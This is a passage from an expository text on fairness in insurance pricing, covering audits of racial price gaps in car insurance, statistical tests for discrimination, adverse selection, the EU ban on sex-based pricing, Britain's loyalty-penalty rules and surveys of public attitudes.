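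British journalists have run a simpler test using names. Busca's *Algorithmic pricing in insurance* describes one by the BBC program *You and Yours*, which suggested that people with names common among ethnic minorities may get higher car insurance quotes than people with traditional English names. *The Sun* ran a similar story about Admiral and M&S. Christopher Woolard of the Financial Conduct Authority told a parliamentary committee that the regulator was aware of serious concerns about race and ethnicity. This kind of test can detect prices that depend on names, but not higher prices charged to everyone in neighborhoods with many minority residents.

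### Changing the address

An auditor tests for that by keeping the driver the same and changing the address. The best-known audit of this kind is *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, which ProPublica and Consumer Reports published in April 2017. The journalists obtained quotes from a commercial data provider and asked every state for insurers' payouts by ZIP code. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied the payout data.

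ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares insurers' quotes for a standard driver across ZIP codes. She is a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. For each insurer, the journalists fitted one curve relating her quote to average liability payouts per car in mostly minority ZIP codes, and another for the remaining ZIP codes. They then compared the average quotes that the two curves predicted. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with all 44 of their driver profiles.

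In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in minority ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with similar payouts. In Missouri, 21 of 25 insurers also had gaps above 10%, as did 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, but only in the riskiest areas of those three states. In Chicago, for example, Geico Casualty quoted the standard driver $409 a year in East Garfield Park, which is mostly minority, and $338 in Lake View, which is mostly white. Yet insurers had paid out less per car in East Garfield Park ($172) than in Lake View ($216).

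That pair is not typical of Chicago. A 1972 state law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city, and 21 of the 34 insurers charged at most 5% more in the city's minority ZIP codes. The largest gaps were elsewhere in Illinois.

### What average losses leave out

The industry's main objection was that average payouts in a ZIP code do not show what a particular driver would cost there. Lynch (2017), then chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, gave an example in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*. Suppose people who drive 10,000 miles a year each cost an insurer $200, and people who drive 5,000 each cost $100. Everyone in one area drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority area drives 5,000. A driver who covers 10,000 miles should pay $200 in either area, but that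 is twice the average loss in the minority area.

*ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (Insurance Journal, 2017) reports the two organizations' reply that they had compared minority areas only with areas that had similar payouts. This answers the example but not the objection behind it, because the same driver can cost more to insure in one area than in another with the same average payout. If drivers in one area cover 10,000 miles at 1.5 cents a mile in claims, and drivers in another cover 5,000 miles on more dangerous roads at 3 cents a mile, both areas average $150 per car. But someone who drives 10,000 miles costs $150 in the first area and $300 in the second.

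Differences in how much cover people buy could bias the results in the same direction. The standard driver buys liability cover of up to $300,000 per accident for injuries. If people in minority areas more often buy the legal minimum, insurers pay less per crash there, and average payouts there understate what insurers would pay for the standard driver. California's figures avoid this problem because they count payouts only up to the minimum cover.

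Credit scores could have the opposite effect. Drivers with low scores tend to make more claims. If they are more common in minority areas, as the FTC's findings suggest, a driver with excellent credit should cost less to insure there than in a white area with the same average losses. ProPublica's method would then understate the overcharge. Area averages cannot show which of these effects is larger.

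Another objection was that one insurer's losses may differ from the industry average. ProPublica could check this for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses by area in a California filing. Using those losses, ProPublica found a gap of 21% at a Nationwide subsidiary, compared with 14% using the state's figures. This evidence is useful, but it covers one company, and Nationwide's figures are still averages over all its customers in each area.

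The industry prefers to compare what insurers collect in an area with what they pay out there. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch 2021) reports what appear to be loss ratios of 55.0% in Chicago's minority neighborhoods and 53.8% in its other neighborhoods. In the rest of Illinois, the figures were 57.2% in minority areas and 58.5% in other areas. If these are loss ratios, drivers in minority areas got back about as much per dollar of premium as other drivers.

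Both sides' figures can be right. If the insurers in the mileage example charge each driver exactly what that driver costs, the loss ratio is 100% in both areas, and the standard driver still pays twice as much in one as in the other. But equal loss ratios don't prove that insurers charge each driver fairly, since overcharges and undercharges within an area can cancel out.

State regulators with access to more data reached mixed conclusions. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) found no evidence that drivers in expensive territories paid more relative to risk. If anything, loss ratios were higher there. Yet the factors insurers used to adjust prices for territory were nearly twice as high in areas with the largest minority populations as in those with the smallest, and minority share alone accounted for 70% of the variation in these factors.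 The department concluded that any pricing based purely on geographic risk will largely divide people by race.

California's regulator first dismissed ProPublica's method as flawed, then adapted it to examine insurers' filings. ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates* reports that the regulator made Nationwide and USAA change their rates in September 2017. California lets insurers with too few claims in a ZIP code combine it with neighboring ones, and officials said both companies had applied this rule incorrectly. ProPublica's quotes could not have identified that error, but they gave officials a reason to look for it. The regulator still maintained that ProPublica had found no valid legal issues, and it did not investigate past overcharges.

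### The Illinois quotes reanalyzed

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (May 2026), Fei Huang and Giles Hooker returned to the Illinois quotes. They used quotes for the same standard driver from 34 insurers in 923 ZIP codes. In 104 of those ZIP codes, at least half the population was non-white. The average quote in those 104 was $482, which was 35% higher than the $356 average in the others. Average payouts were only about 12% higher in the 104 ZIP codes.

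For each insurer, they fitted the regression

log P = μ + βA + γ log L + ψC,

where P is the quote, A is 1 for a minority ZIP code, L is the average loss per car there, and C is 1 for Chicago. A minority ZIP code then has a quote e^β times as high as another with the same average loss, on the same side of the Chicago boundary. Conditional demographic parity, with area losses and Chicago as the legitimate factors, requires β to be 0. The estimates of e^β run from 1.09 to 1.43.

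Huang and Hooker put this gap at $34 to $158 a year. They apply each insurer's percentage to $370, the average quote across all 34 insurers, so the dollar gap would be different at an unusually cheap or expensive insurer. Their regression also assumes the same percentage gap inside and outside Chicago, although ProPublica had found little or no gap within the city at most insurers. Outside the city, the regression may be comparing minority suburbs with distant farming towns that have similar payouts. Some of the gap could therefore reflect traffic or other local conditions that past payouts do not fully capture.

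The data have other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The quotes date from 2017 and the payouts from 2012 to 2014. A white driver in a minority ZIP code gets the same high quote as a Black neighbor, so the gap is between places, not people. A quote is also only an offer, and the driver may turn it down for a cheaper one.

### Standard errors when prices have no noise

The main purpose of the reanalysis was to correct the statistics. A regression reports a standard error for each coefficient, which indicates how far the estimate might be from the true value. The usual formula treats each price as the regression's prediction plus random noise, and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. But a pricing algorithm always returns the same quote for the same details, so the part of a quote that the regression misses comes from features of the algorithm, such as territory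 boundaries. That part may also be larger in some kinds of area than others.

Uncertainty remains because an auditor who sampled different ZIP codes would get a different β. To measure it correctly, the auditor has to let the size of the errors vary. With xᵢ for the variables describing ZIP code i, X for the table of all of them, and rᵢ for the part of the quote that the regression misses, the two formulas for the variance are

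usual: σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ² is the average of rᵢ²

corrected: (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹.

Suppose an insurer quotes 340 in half of 900 white ZIP codes and 360 in the other half, and quotes 400 in half of 100 minority ZIP codes and 500 in the other half. The average gap is 100. The usual standard error is 1.9, but the correct one is 5.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 minority ZIP codes, where quotes vary most. If the spreads are swapped, the usual figure is 5.0 and the correct one is 1.9. The usual figure can therefore be too low or too high, so an auditor cannot correct it by always rounding up.

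In the Illinois data, the corrected standard error of β was between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual one, and for 14 insurers it differed by more than 15%. No conclusion about the price gap changed, because every gap was many times its standard error under either formula. The correction also assumes that the ZIP codes are independent draws. Insurers group neighboring ZIP codes into territories and price them alike, so 923 ZIP codes provide less evidence than 923 unrelated places would.

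### Who has to prove what

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap, and the insurer passes unless the data contradict that assumption. Huang and Hooker propose *equivalence testing*, which drug regulators use to establish that two medicines work alike. This test assumes the gap is too large. The insurer passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, lies within a tolerance chosen in advance. The insurer fails if the whole interval lies outside that tolerance. If the interval crosses the boundary, the result is "insufficient information", and the auditor needs more data.

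An insurer with an estimated gap of $10 and a standard error of $8 passes the ordinary test because the gap is not significant. If the tolerance is $18.50, which is 5% of the average Illinois quote, an equivalence test is inconclusive because the confidence interval runs from −$3 to $23 and so extends beyond the tolerance. With four times as much data, the standard error falls to $4 and the interval narrows to between $3 and $17. The insurer now fails the ordinary test because the gap is significant, but it passes the equivalence test because the whole interval is within the tolerance.

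This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable when the company controls the algorithm and can generate as many quotes as an auditor wants. But more quotes will not always help. For example, Illinois has a limited number of minority ZIP codes, and collecting more quotes in them does not increase that number.

To pass in the reanalysis, an insurer had to meet both the 5% tolerance from Colorado's draft test and a looser one that allows quotes in minority areas to be up to 25% higher. All 34 insurers failed, because every interval lies entirely above 5%. But under the looser tolerance alone, 17 would pass, nine would fail and eight would get no verdict. Huang and Hooker write that no interval comes near the looser limit, but their results table contradicts this.

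### From no insurers flagged to 16

The correction matters much more in their test for proxy discrimination, which works like the last step of Colorado's draft test. They check γ, the coefficient on average losses, because the public data contain no other variable to check.

To judge whether the change is larger than chance would produce, an auditor needs its standard error. If γ is the estimate without the minority variable and γ′ the estimate with it,

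Var(γ − γ′) = Var(γ) + Var(γ′) − 2 Cov(γ, γ′).

Both estimates use the same quotes, so they rise and fall together. According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice leaves out the covariance term, as if the estimates came from separate data. If each estimate has a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of the change is 14.1 without that term and 1.4 with it.

The correction was about this large for every Illinois insurer. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, γ changes by 12.5% when the researchers add the minority variable. The change divided by its standard error is 1.3 under the old formula and 15.7 under the new one, and values above 1.645 count as significant. None of the 34 insurers has a significant change under the old formula, and all of them do under the new one. The researchers flag an insurer only if γ also changes by more than 10%, and 16 insurers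 meet both conditions. Two passages in the paper give the number as 17, but the results table supports 34 significant changes and 16 flags. The researchers chose the 10% threshold themselves, and raising it to 11% would remove the flag from five of the 16.

These flags are weaker evidence about proxies than they seem. By the omitted-variable formula, γ changes by the price gap, β, times a number that measures how closely minority ZIP codes and high losses go together. That number depends only on the ZIP codes, so it is the same for every insurer, about 0.09 here. The change in γ is therefore just the price gap on a smaller scale, and an insurer with a clear gap will tend to show a clear change.

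The 10% rule can flag an insurer with a smaller price gap and not one with a larger gap. State Farm Mutual's quotes are 25% higher in minority areas, but the rule does not flag it because γ changes by only 7.4%. USAA Casualty's quotes are 9.5% higher, and the rule flags it because γ changes by 11.5%. The percentage change in γ is larger for USAA because its γ is small to begin with. Its quotes rise by about 5% when average losses double, compared with about 21% at State Farm. Insurers also do not necessarily price from the state's loss averages, so a flag does not identify a rating factor that stands in for race. UNSW BusinessThink reports Huang's caution that the analysis is meant to illustrate the method.

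### What a price gap proves without claims data

Three insurers could all quote 380 in the city and 220 in the country for different reasons. The first charges the unaware premium in the pool, so 60 of the 160 difference is a proxy effect. The second covers drivers whose group makes no difference to their losses, and living in the city adds 160 to those losses. The third covers drivers for whom living in the city adds only 100 to their losses, from 250 to 350, but it charges city customers 30 more and country customers 30 less because city customers seldom compare prices.

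An auditor with quotes alone cannot tell these insurers apart. With average losses by area, the auditor could identify the third, whose prices do not match those losses, but could not distinguish the first from the second, because both have average losses of 380 in the city and 220 in the country. Distinguishing those two requires individual claims that record each driver's group. A gap in quotes between areas therefore proves that the standard driver pays more in one of them, which matters for affordability, but it does not show that the insurer charges her more than she would cost to insure.

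A regulator can go beyond quoted prices and examine what customers pay. In its *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, Washington, DC's insurance regulator, DISB, found that Black and Hispanic drivers with car insurance were paying higher premiums. The examiners pointed to possible systemic causes of higher losses that are correlated with race, and to rating factors and policy features that may raise these drivers' premiums. They did not believe that race itself makes a driver riskier.

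## What happened when pricing rules changed

The example so far has assumed that the same 1,000 drivers stay in the pool whatever they pay. Real customers can buy less cover, switch insurers or go without, and insurers can redesign what they sell. These responses affect who gains and who loses when a government changes the pricing rules.

### Why insurers ration cheap cover

Adverse selection can do harm even when no insurer loses money. In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed a market in which customers know their own risk but insurers cannot observe it. Insurers in their model offer two contracts, one with full cover at a high rate and one with a little cover at a low rate, and customers reveal their risk by the contract they choose.

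Suppose 1,000 people each have $20,000 and could lose $10,000 of it this year. The chance of loss is 1% for 800 of them and 4% for the other 200. If insurers could observe these risks and charged no loadings, everyone could buy full cover, for $100 in the low-risk group and $400 in the high-risk group. If insurers can't observe the risks, a $100 policy would attract everybody and cost the insurer an average of $160 per customer.

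Insurers can still sell cover at the low rate if they limit the amount so that high-risk customers would rather pay $400 for full cover. The limit depends on how much people dislike risk. If the value they place on wealth rises with its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, the limit is about $2,450 of cover, for $24.50. Low-risk customers get only about a quarter of the cover they want, which is as bad for them as losing $19 a year. High-risk customers still pay $400. If a test could reveal everyone's risk, a law that stopped insurers from using it would harm low-risk customers without helping anyone.

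That result assumes that every contract breaks even. In a later version of the model, insurers can lose money on the full cover and recover the loss from the partial cover. High-risk customers then have less reason to choose the partial cover, so insurers can raise the amount it covers. In this version, hiding people's risk helps high-risk customers at the expense of low-risk ones.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that such a market may have no stable outcome. In this example, that happens if fewer than about 8% of customers are high-risk. A rival could then attract everyone with a single contract, but it would lose its low-risk customers to another rival offering a cheaper policy with less coverage.

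### How much harm it does in practice

Researchers have found adverse selection in some markets. In Britain, people can choose an annuity with a guarantee period, during which it keeps paying even if they die. *Mandates and the Cost of Asymmetric Information* (2013) describes earlier evidence that what buyers privately know about how long they are likely to live affects both the guarantee they choose and its price.

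Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) reviews work by several of them. David Hemenway argued in 1990 that the opposite pattern, in which lower-risk people buy more insurance, is equally likely. That would happen if cautious people both took fewer risks and bought more cover.

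Finding adverse selection also does not show how much harm it does. In *The Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf (2007) prove that nobody can infer the harm from the amount of adverse selection observed in a market without also knowing how much people value the cover they give up. In the example above, low-risk customers go without three quarters of the cover they want, yet each loses the equivalent of only $19 a year. That is still half of the $38 that full cover at $100 would be worth to them, and people who disliked risk more would lose more.

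The EU ban on pricing by sex applies to every insurer, and basic car insurance is compulsory, so drivers cannot avoid the ban by switching insurers or going uninsured. Adverse selection can still affect optional cover.

### A ban on sex-based annuity prices

An annuity pays a retired person an income for life, so it costs insurers more to cover women, who live longer on average. Before the EU ban, *Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) estimated what would happen if British insurers had to offer men and women the same terms. At the time, people with certain pension savings had to use much of the money to buy an annuity, but they could choose which type.

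The researchers used data on British annuity buyers to build a model with two kinds of people, short-lived and long-lived. Men are more often short-lived, but both kinds exist in each sex, and insurers cannot tell which kind a buyer is. Insurers can still separate them by offering an annuity whose payments start high and fall over time, which appeals mainly to people who do not expect to live long. The researchers then calculated how the contracts on offer would change if insurers had to ignore sex.

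If everyone had to take the same level annuity, the ban would transfer 7.1% of the average man's retirement wealth to women. But insurers can still offer front-loaded annuities, which more men than women choose, and this reduces the transfer. The researchers considered a range of possible outcomes. At the low end, the transfer is 2.1% to 4.1%, depending on how much people dislike risk. Insurers' response can therefore cancel 43% to 71% of the transfer that the same ban would achieve in a state pension.

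Under the middle assumption about risk, a ban adds about £3,390 to the value of a £100,000 pension fund for the average woman and wastes only an estimated £25 per person. The waste arises because the falling payments leave people who are likely to die early with too little income if they do live to an old age.

These figures depend heavily on whether buyers can save and which payment patterns insurers can offer. If annuity buyers could not save, the ban would have no effect, because insurers could separate the two kinds of people at almost no cost by offering short-lived people an annuity whose payments stay steady until a very old age and then drop sharply. If insurers could offer only payments that rise or fall at a constant rate, the £3,390 would shrink to £2,250 and the waste would grow to £136. Finkelstein and colleagues tested this second case because real British annuities were simpler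 than those in their main model.

The study's largest limitation is that everyone in its model has to buy. In a voluntary market, men who dislike the new terms could stay out, and this could be the main harm of a ban. Finkelstein and colleagues expect a ban to do more harm in such a market, and they cite research on US health insurance that found fewer people had cover after similar restrictions. Britain has since stopped requiring people to buy annuities, so the £25 estimate is a poor guide to the effect of the EU ban there today.

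### What the EU ban did to car insurance prices

Before December 2012, car insurance prices differed between men and women mainly among young drivers. The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) found that men and women aged 40 paid the same because their claims did not differ. A ban on pricing by sex could therefore change prices a lot for drivers under 25 and hardly at all for most others.

Early British quotes followed that pattern. Uswitch (2013), a price comparison service, compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers from before and after the change. Average premiums rose 8% for women and fell 6% for men, narrowing the gap between them from 14% to 2%. Quotes for women aged 17 and 18 rose 50%. In another early comparison, reported in Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013), premiums for women aged 17 to 19 rose by £231.

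Results for the first full year look quite different. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) reports that the comparison site GoCompare examined 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. GoCompare found that women's premiums fell by £59 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9.

But the ban did not necessarily make insurance cheaper for women. British premiums had already fallen by 10.6% in the year before October 2012, according to Claims Journal's *Female Drivers in the UK Still Benefit From Lower Car Insurance Premiums* (2012). If prices would have kept falling without the ban, women may have paid less than the year before but more than they otherwise would have. The same trend could hide most of the increase for the youngest women. Comparing men's prices with women's avoids much of this problem, because a general fall in prices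 affects both.

Figures from other countries also show men's and women's prices converging. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2015) cites an industry estimate that car insurance in Sweden became about 10% more expensive for young women and cheaper by a corresponding amount for young men. In Italy, young women had paid 18% less than young men, but their premiums then rose by up to 18% while young men's fell by 10%. The Commission judged the overall effect on prices to be "very limited", though it admitted that the evidence was thin and that insurers had faced other new rules at the same time.

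Some writers still claim that the ban raised prices for everyone, although the figures for young men in Britain, Sweden and Italy contradict this. Baumann and Loi repeat the claim in their case for sufficiency, citing only Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization*. *Injustice by Generalization* relies on a story in the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, published three weeks after the ban took effect and headlined "More expensive for all". But as Schanze summarizes it, the story reported small benefits for the sex that had previously paid more, so even the original source does not support the claim.

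Average prices may have risen in some places. In research that Aseervatham and colleagues review, Oxera found that car premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands, where insurers already could not price by sex, were higher than the weighted average of separate prices for men and women would have been. Insurers may add a margin when they are unsure who will buy at the new price. They also have to pay to make the change, which the Commission estimated would cost about €14 million in Spain and €7.7 million in the Netherlands.

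### Men's and women's prices drift apart again

The gap between men's and women's average premiums in Britain later widened again. According to Ledger Insights, the comparison site Confused.com found that men paid £27 more than women on average just after the ban, £51 more two years later and £101 more two years after that. Men and women differ in the cars they own and how far they drive, so these averages do not show that insurers broke the law.

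Part of the gap may have come from occupation. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) summarizes a 2015 study by the economist Stephen McDonald, who found that men under 50 still appeared to pay more than women. Civil engineers, most of whom are men, paid 13% above the average, and dental nurses, most of whom are women, paid 10% below it. If engineers of both sexes make more claims than dental nurses of the same sex, some of this difference would remain under a discrimination-free premium, and the rest would be a proxy effect.

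Aseervatham and colleagues estimated the likely size of that effect using data from before the ban. They worked out how each factor affected the 2011 premiums of about 37,700 customers of a German car insurer. They then compared two ways of removing sex from the pricing: deleting it, or using Pope and Sydnor's method, which stops other factors from standing in for it. Both gave nearly the same prices for most ages, but they differed for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women. Between ages 21 and 25, men's cars had an average engine power of 78 kilowatts and women's 59, so engine power reveals a good deal about a young driver's sex.

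The researchers worked from prices instead of claims, so their results show what this insurer would probably charge if it kept its old pricing habits, not what it charged after the ban.

### When pooling covers more losses

The British actuary Guy Thomas argues that bans should be judged by *loss coverage*, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance covers, rather than by the number of people insured. Most economic criticism of bans starts from the worry that fewer people will buy insurance, but Thomas shows that some adverse selection can increase loss coverage.

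The same 800 people with a 1% risk and 200 people with a 4% risk, all facing a loss of the same size, can expect 8 + 8 = 16 losses in total. If insurers charge each group a price that matches its risk and half of each group buys, the policies cover 4 + 4 = 8 of those losses, or 50%. If insurers must instead charge everyone 2% of the amount insured, suppose the number of low-risk buyers falls from 400 to 300 and the number of high-risk buyers rises from 100 to 150. The policies then cover 3 + 6 = 9 losses, or 56%. Insurers break even, since 450 customers paying 2% each pay enough in total to cover 9 losses. Fifty fewer people are insured, but insurance covers more of the losses.

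The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price. *Elasticity* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. In Thomas's case, it is about 0.4 for low-risk people, a quarter of whose buyers leave when the price doubles, and about 0.6 for high-risk people. Suppose instead that both groups have the same constant elasticity, ε, so that

buyers = ½ × group size × (price / risk)^−ε.

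The price at which insurers break even then varies with ε, and so does loss coverage:

| Elasticity | Single price | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Expected losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 283 | 141 | 53% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 35 | 138 | 37% |

If the elasticity of demand is 1, each group spends the same total on insurance whatever the price. Since premiums equal expected claims, insurance still covers exactly half of expected losses. Pooling covers more losses if the elasticity is below 1 and fewer if it is above 1.

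Thomas's argument also depends on some people going without insurance even at a price equal to their risk. In the Rothschild and Stiglitz example, everyone would buy full cover if insurers could observe risk. If insurers could not observe it, loss coverage would fall from 100% to 62%, with high-risk people fully insured and low-risk people insured for a quarter of their losses. Thomas's case also assumes that each person either insures the whole loss or buys nothing.

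Loss coverage also rests on a value judgment, that a dollar of expected loss is equally important whoever bears it. By this measure, the 50 high-risk people who gain cover outweigh the 100 low-risk people who give it up. A supporter of risk solidarity will probably accept this, but someone who cares how many families have any protection may not.

### Charging loyal customers more

Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to risk. Insurers practice *price optimization* when they base a price partly on how likely the customer is to leave. Suppose two customers each have an expected loss of 300 and would certainly renew at that price. For each 1 added to the premium, the first customer, who shops around, becomes 1 percentage point less likely to renew, and the second, who is loyal, becomes half a point less likely. The insurer's expected profit is highest if it charges the first customer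 350 and the second 400.

In Britain, many insurers raised prices a little at each renewal, a practice called *price walking*. A customer who had stayed with a home insurer for five years could pay 70% more than a new one, according to Lindley (2020), in *Tackling the loyalty penalty for insurance customers*. Actuarial Post's *FCA measures on loyalty penalty for home and car insurance* reports the Financial Conduct Authority's estimate that 6 million loyal customers would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018, an average of £200 each, had they paid the average price for their risk.

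The British ban on charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones took effect on January 1, 2022. If the insurer in the example has equal numbers of loyal customers and customers who shop around, and must charge them all the same, its most profitable price is about 367. Loyal customers then pay 33 less, and those who shop around pay 17 more. The authority expected regular switchers to pay more, but thought competition would limit the increase.

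The authority's economists evaluated the rule in 2025. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, report these average premiums:

| | New customers | Existing customers | Existing minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, before | £458 | £437 | −£21 |
| Motor, after | £569 | £460 | −£109 |
| Home, before | | | +£95 |
| Home, after | | | +£49 |

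In motor insurance, existing customers are much better risks than new ones, so they should pay considerably less. The small gap between the two groups' premiums before 2022 was a sign of price walking, and the larger gap since then suggests that insurers do less of it. In home insurance, insurers could be following the rule despite the gap that remains, because people who choose a policy for reasons other than price tend to stay longer, and insurers may charge them a higher margin from the start.

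Inflation also pushed premiums up, so those averages cannot show the rule's effect on prices. The economists compared types of policy for which insurers had practiced price walking with types for which they had not. Prices for the two groups had moved in parallel before 2022. They estimate that the rule then cut motor premiums by an average of £6.63, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years that would save customers about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the authority had forecast. They found no significant effect on home insurance prices.

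The motor estimate is small, about 1.5% of what existing customers paid before. It could also be inaccurate because insurers sell both types of policy in the same market, so the rule may have changed prices in the comparison group too. The economists also found that compulsory excesses, the part of a claim the customer has to pay, rose in motor insurance, so a slightly cheaper policy may cover slightly less.

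Chan and colleagues could not tell what kinds of people gained, because their data describe policies rather than the people who hold them. The loyal customers who now pay less may be vulnerable people who struggled to compare prices, or wealthy people who never bothered. The customers who lost cheap introductory offers may include poor families who used to switch every year. The rule makes insurers treat people of equal risk more alike, but nobody has shown that it moved money from richer to poorer customers.

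### Why a fair cost model can still lead to unfair prices

Most research on fair premiums covers only the expected loss. Boonen and colleagues, for example, explicitly set aside competition and loyalty. Fei Huang and Hajime Shimao's 2025 work goes further and, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, finds that customers' responses and price optimization can undo fairness constraints on the cost model.

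For example, suppose the insurer of the pool of 1,000 drivers starts from the discrimination-free premiums, 250 in the country and 350 in the city, and adds a loading. Drivers respond to price like the two customers above, so the most profitable loading is 50 for those who shop around and 100 for those who don't. The insurer doesn't know which group anyone belongs to, but suppose 80% of A drivers and 40% of B drivers shop around in both areas. In the country, A drivers then pay 310 on average and B drivers 330, although the cost model gives them all the same figure. Across the whole pool, the gap between the groups' average premiums widens from 60 to 80.

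A regulator could respond by requiring one price for everyone in the same area:

| Drivers | Discrimination-free premium | Price if they shop around | Price if they don't | Single price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 250 | 300 | 350 | 308 |
| City | 350 | 400 | 450 | 418 |

B drivers' average premium falls from 410 to 396, while A drivers' average stays at 330. Premiums rise for the 600 drivers who shop around (four fifths of A drivers and 200 B drivers) and fall for the 400 who don't. The gap between the groups is still 66 because the insurer can charge a higher loading in the city, where fewer drivers shop around. To bring the gap back to 60, the regulator would also have to require the same loading in both areas.

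In this example one insurer sets all the prices. With strong competition, rivals would try to win over loyal customers too, and loadings would shrink. But competition also makes it harder to keep a fairness rule's cross-subsidy, unless the rule binds every insurer.

Constraints can also change how much insurers invest in their models. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* cites studies by Runshan Fu, Hajime Shimao and others, who find that firms put less effort into accuracy when they expect to have to equalize outcomes between groups, and that this happens in the settings where better models would matter most. An insurer might therefore never collect mileage, and so never discover that half of the B drivers in the country cost 240 instead of 300.

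## What the public, regulators and insurers say is fair

A rule that shares costs between people with different risks needs public support, because people who pay more under it can vote against it. In *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance*, Dixon and Anderson (2024) of the research institute RAND surveyed a representative sample of US adults about health, term life, car and flood insurance. The sample had 867 people, according to Bell (2024), a trade reporter.

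### Risks people can control

Bell reports that more than 60% of respondents accepted higher health insurance premiums for smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. Fewer than 30% supported basing premiums on sex, age, race, past illness, genetic traits or exposure to pollution. About 45% supported charging obese people more, perhaps because people disagree about how much control they have over their weight. Claims Journal (2024) reports that only 6% wanted higher premiums for people with certain genetic disorders.

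These answers broadly follow the responsibility argument. They also match most of US health insurance law, except that insurers may charge older adults more.

About two-thirds of respondents supported higher premiums for homes at higher risk of flooding, but fewer than 40% did when the owner had a low income and few assets. The owner's income does not change the risk of a flood, so some respondents must have considered ability to pay as well as control.

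More than half also preferred a plan in which owners of low-risk homes pay $500 or $1,000 extra to reduce premiums in high-risk areas. If the same people answered both flood questions, at least one in six supported both higher premiums for risky homes and a subsidy for them. These views are compatible, because risky homes can still have higher premiums after the subsidy. For example, if half of homes cost insurers $1,000 a year and half cost $5,000, a transfer of $1,000 per home would make the premiums $2,000 and $4,000.

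Zhang and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that the public prefers a middle ground, and the answers about floods support this. Their α sets how far prices may differ between groups. But a regulator would still have to decide which factors α should apply to, since most respondents accept a surcharge for smoking and hardly any accept one for a genetic disorder.

### Factors with an obvious link to losses

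In February 2019, Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, asked 1,095 US adults about 16 kinds of data that a car insurer might use and 16 that a lender might use. The insurance question explained that the company would charge likely claimants more or might refuse to cover them. It added that, according to the company's statistical analysis, each kind of data helped predict claims. People then rated how fair it was to use each one, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). These are some of the average ratings that Kiviat reports:

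| Data | Car insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | not asked |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Hard braking and sharp turns | 3.20 | not asked |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Time of day a person drives | 2.63 | not asked |
| Zip code | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Sex | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

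People choose their groceries, yet respondents thought it about as unfair for a car insurer to use grocery purchases as to use race, so control is not enough to make a factor acceptable. Respondents' views also depended on which company used the factor. About 75% thought it fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33% thought it fair for a lender. For credit scores, the figures were 36% for a car insurer and 68% for a lender. People have the same control over their credit score whichever company uses it, so the difference must come from how relevant the score seems to the company's business.

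When Kiviat asked people to explain their ratings, few of those who approved of a factor relied on the statistics. Most looked for a reason the factor would predict claims. Some defended credit scores, for example, by saying that people who are responsible with money probably drive responsibly too.

Respondents who objected to a factor most often said that it grouped people who had done the same thing for very different reasons. One said of late-night driving, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." An actuary would not object to grouping the two drivers if they were equally likely to crash, but this respondent wanted the members of a class to be equally blameworthy, which even perfect data on risk would not ensure.

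Kiviat concludes that people do not object to group averages in general. Few people complained that data on hard braking group reckless drivers with careful ones who brake to avoid a crash. In *Manhart*, the US Supreme Court argued that an average that is true of women as a group may not describe a particular woman, and the same argument would apply to hard-braking data.

### House numbers, step counters and car trackers

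Newer pricing methods use more data, including records of how customers behave. For *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (2025), Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues surveyed 999 people in the Netherlands about such methods. They described each practice, such as a car insurer setting premiums by postal code, in a sentence or two. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I think this practice is fair" from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

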